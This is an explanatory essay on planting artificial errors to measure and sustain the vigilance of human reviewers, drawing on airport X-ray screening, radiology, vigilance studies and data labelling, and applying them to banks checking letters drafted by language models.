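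Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets scattered through the task would work as well as a burst. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls. Each did 250 ordinary trials without feedback, in which a tenth of the displays contained a T. They did another 250 ordinary trials with 50 extra trials that gave feedback, either in one burst or spread throughout. Both arrangements improved detection of Ts in the ordinary trials by a similar amount, and false alarms stayed very rare. Scattered targets are more practical for an airport because they don't interrupt the work and can be used to track a screener's performance over time.

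In a later experiment, 81 students looked for either a T or an O. The researchers planted one letter four times as often as the other. This table shows how often students found the letters that were not planted:

| | Share of displays containing the letter, without and with planting | Found without planting | Found with planting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter planted often | 10% and 27.5% | 70.5% | 78.9% |
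| Letter planted rarely | 10% and 12.5% | 66.9% | 69.9% |

Only the improvement for the frequently planted letter was statistically significant. In another version, the researchers planted only one of the two letters, and students got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes that resembled the frequently planted letter, which may explain the result. So planted targets mainly taught students what to look for, rather than making them more careful in general.

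About half of the 81 students received no feedback on the planted letters, but planting still helped them find the frequent letter. Students who received feedback found more letters overall (75% against 68%), but their advantage was not significantly larger when letters were planted, so some of it may have come from differences between the two groups. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback because, without it, a planted target that someone misses can't change their idea of how common targets are.

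### Screeners and radiologists at work

Trained people also miss rare targets. Wolfe and colleagues gave newly trained airport screeners five sets of X-ray images, with threats rare in every set except the fourth. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that the screeners did better in the fourth set and that some of the benefit carried over to the fifth. This supports using bursts of practice with frequent threats, but the screeners saw only one set afterward, so the study can't show whether the benefit would last for a whole shift.

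A study of radiologists tested them in conditions closer to ordinary work. The researchers took 100 breast scans, half of them with cancer, and slipped them into a hospital's normal workload over many months. The radiologists had agreed to this, and the researchers had safeguards in place. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers, more than twice the rate when they read the same scans as a set in which half had cancer. The researchers had chosen fairly subtle cancers, so the 30% isn't an estimate for all cancers.

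Some evidence suggests that threat image projection itself improves detection. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that did not. Screeners also found the work more engaging. However, airports that install the software may also improve their training, and outsiders can't easily separate the two effects because data on screeners' performance are classified. An alternative to planting is to have two people read each scan. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over this method.

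### Rarity and tiredness

A reviewer can also miss errors because their attention declines during a shift. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this in the 1940s, after radar operators had missed signals on long watches. Volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in regular steps, and were supposed to press a key when it occasionally jumped twice as far. They missed about 15% of these jumps in the first half-hour and about 25% in later half-hours.

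Mackworth's signals didn't become rarer as the session went on, so a change in frequency can't explain the decline in detection. His signals were also brief, whereas an X-ray image or a draft letter stays on the screen until the reviewer decides. Rarity can cause misses even when a reviewer is fresh, and although a break may restore attention, it doesn't make errors more common.

The US Transportation Security Administration limits screeners to 30 minutes at a time on the X-ray machine. Speed, Silva and colleagues say in *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers* that it is unclear where this limit came from, and they propose ways to test it. An office that reviews language-model outputs could use planted errors to help set its own limit. If reviewers caught 80% of them in the first hour and 60% in the fourth, shorter sessions would probably help.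 If they caught 60% in every hour, the office should look for another cause of the misses, such as the rarity of errors or a poorly designed review screen.

### Planting errors among a model's outputs

In June, Crosman (2026) reported in *Another potential AI problem* that bank leaders and industry observers fear "automation complacency" among workers who check language models that are usually right. A bank could measure this by planting errors in the models' output and counting how many the workers catch.

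Suppose a model drafts letters about loan payments. Software copies a letter that staff have confirmed is correct, replaces the payment date with a wrong one and puts the copy in the reviewer's queue. A hidden label stops the software from sending the copy, even if the reviewer approves it. After the reviewer decides, the software displays a notice that the letter was a test, highlights the wrong date and withdraws the copy.

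At an airport, the planted gun exists only on the screen, so no passenger can carry it onto a plane. A planted letter can cause real harm if the hidden label fails, so the bank should test that safeguard before it plants anything. Medical notes need even more care, because a doctor who approves a note with a planted wrong dose may remember the dose after the software has withdrawn the note. The software therefore has to show the correction immediately, and using fictitious patients would be safer.

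To measure a catch rate near 70% to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, the bank needs

*n* = 1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.1² ≈ 81 planted errors

Measuring it to within five points would take about 320 planted errors. Relying on natural errors would take far more work, because if 1% of letters are wrong, staff would have to make gold answers for about 8,000 letters to find 80.

If the bank planted all 80 errors at once, it would change the reviewer's job by making errors much more common. Adding even 20 planted errors to 1,000 letters, 10 of which are already wrong, would raise the share of wrong letters from 1% to 2.9% (30 in 1,020), and two-thirds of the errors would be artificial. At this rate, planting 80 errors would take 4,080 letters, or about eight working weeks for one reviewer handling 100 a day, the pace of Anterior's clinicians.

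Planting errors can therefore raise the catch rate it measures. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors when 2.9% of letters are wrong might catch a smaller share when only 1% are. If the bank measured its reviewers for two months and then stopped planting errors, the 70% might no longer apply.

On the other hand, 20 planted errors may be too few to improve anyone's attention. In the experiment with Ts and Os, the letter that students got better at finding appeared in 27.5% of displays. To make 27.5% of its queue wrong, the bank would have to add about 365 planted errors to the 1,000 letters, giving reviewers over a third more to read. Planting only a few errors is more useful for measuring reviewers than for keeping them alert.

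### Estimating the errors that reviewers missed

The bank can also use planted errors to estimate how many natural errors the reviewer missed. Suppose the reviewer catches 14 of the 20 planted errors, or 70%, and also finds seven natural ones. If natural errors are equally easy to catch, those seven are about 70% of the total, so there were about 10 and the reviewer missed about three. But if the reviewer catches only half of the natural errors, there were about 14 and the reviewer missed about seven. The estimate depends heavily on how closely the planted errors resemble natural ones.

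To measure false overrides as well, the bank has to recheck the ordinary letters that the reviewer rejected. If the reviewer rejected 40 of the 1,000 and seven of those were wrong, the other 33 were false overrides, or 3.3% of the 990 correct letters.

Planted errors should also cover the kinds of failure that matter. The students did not get better at finding a letter that researchers never planted, which suggests that a bank that planted only wrong dates would get reviewers who improved only at catching wrong dates. To test whether reviewers notice omissions, the bank could delete the sentence about a late fee. But if it divides 80 planted errors equally among four kinds, it has only 20 of each, so its estimate of the catch rate for any one kind could be off by about 20 percentage points either way.

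### Hidden test items in practice

Researchers have planted mistakes in AI-drafted replies to patients and in diagnostic advice, but only in single sessions, so neither experiment tested whether regular planting keeps reviewers alert. Companies that pay people to label data for AI systems have more experience with planting, as they often mix in items with known answers to score the labellers.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment on one such platform, DiagnosUs. Labellers judged whether pictures of white blood cells showed "blast" cells, which are cancerous. Blasts always made up 20% of the unlabelled pictures, but the researchers set their share of the gold items, which came with feedback, at either 20% or 50%. Labellers missed fewer blasts in the unlabelled pictures when half the gold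 items were blasts. Misses and false alarms also became more evenly balanced, so some of the improvement probably came from people answering "blast" more readily.

Asking labellers for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses. A bank could try this with its letters. A reviewer who thinks a letter is 30% likely to be wrong would approve it if forced to choose, but if the reviewer reports the 30%, the bank could send the letter to a colleague.

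Epping and colleagues also show that a second or third opinion may not help when errors are rare. They reanalysed an experiment in which students missed 51.1% of blasts when only a tenth of the cells were blasts. A majority vote of seven students raised the miss rate. If seven people each independently miss a target 51.1% of the time, the majority misses it about 52.4% of the time. The Los Angeles court's gold answers also came from a majority vote, which relies on each annotator being right more often than not, on rare defects as well as on typical files.

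These labellers judged pictures rather than text. A missing payment deadline has no shape or colour for a reviewer to notice, so planted errors may improve the review of letters less than the review of X-rays or cells. The catch rate is calculated the same way for text and pictures.

### Artificial errors, gaming and trust

People may respond differently to artificial errors than to real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that some projected images look unrealistic because of visual flaws or implausible scenes, which could make the method less effective. For example, a gun that appears to float outside a suitcase is too easy to spot. An error planted in a language model's output might similarly stand out if a manager wrote it in a different style from the model's.

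Organisations can test for this. Monichetti and Snyder (2000), in *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation*, set out a test for the Federal Aviation Administration that would compare screeners' performance on real and projected threats. A bank could compare invented errors with real ones from its archive. The real ones should include both errors that reviewers caught, which are likely to be easier to spot than average, and errors that an audit found in approved letters, which are likely to be harder to spot because a reviewer has already missed them once.

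Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests. If planted errors are always wrong dates, or always arrive on Monday morning, reviewers can score well without checking much else. Even honest reviewers can do this, since Becker's students looked first for whatever the researchers planted most often. A bank can make the tests harder to recognise by varying the errors and their timing, but it should still recheck a sample of approved letters now and then. If the catch rate for planted errors rises but the rechecks find as many natural errors as before, reviewers have probably learned to spot the tests.

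Planted errors can also strain trust, especially if staff discover them by accident or lose pay over them. I think the bank should tell reviewers beforehand that it plants errors and how it will use the results. The radiologists who read planted scans had consented and still missed cancers. Immediate feedback also gives reviewers something useful in return.

The bank should be particularly careful about judging individuals. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors in a month, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 48% to 85%. A rule that sent everyone below 70% for retraining would retrain many reviewers who were just unlucky. Pooling several months of results for each person would be fairer, and pooling results across the team would show sooner whether the review is working.
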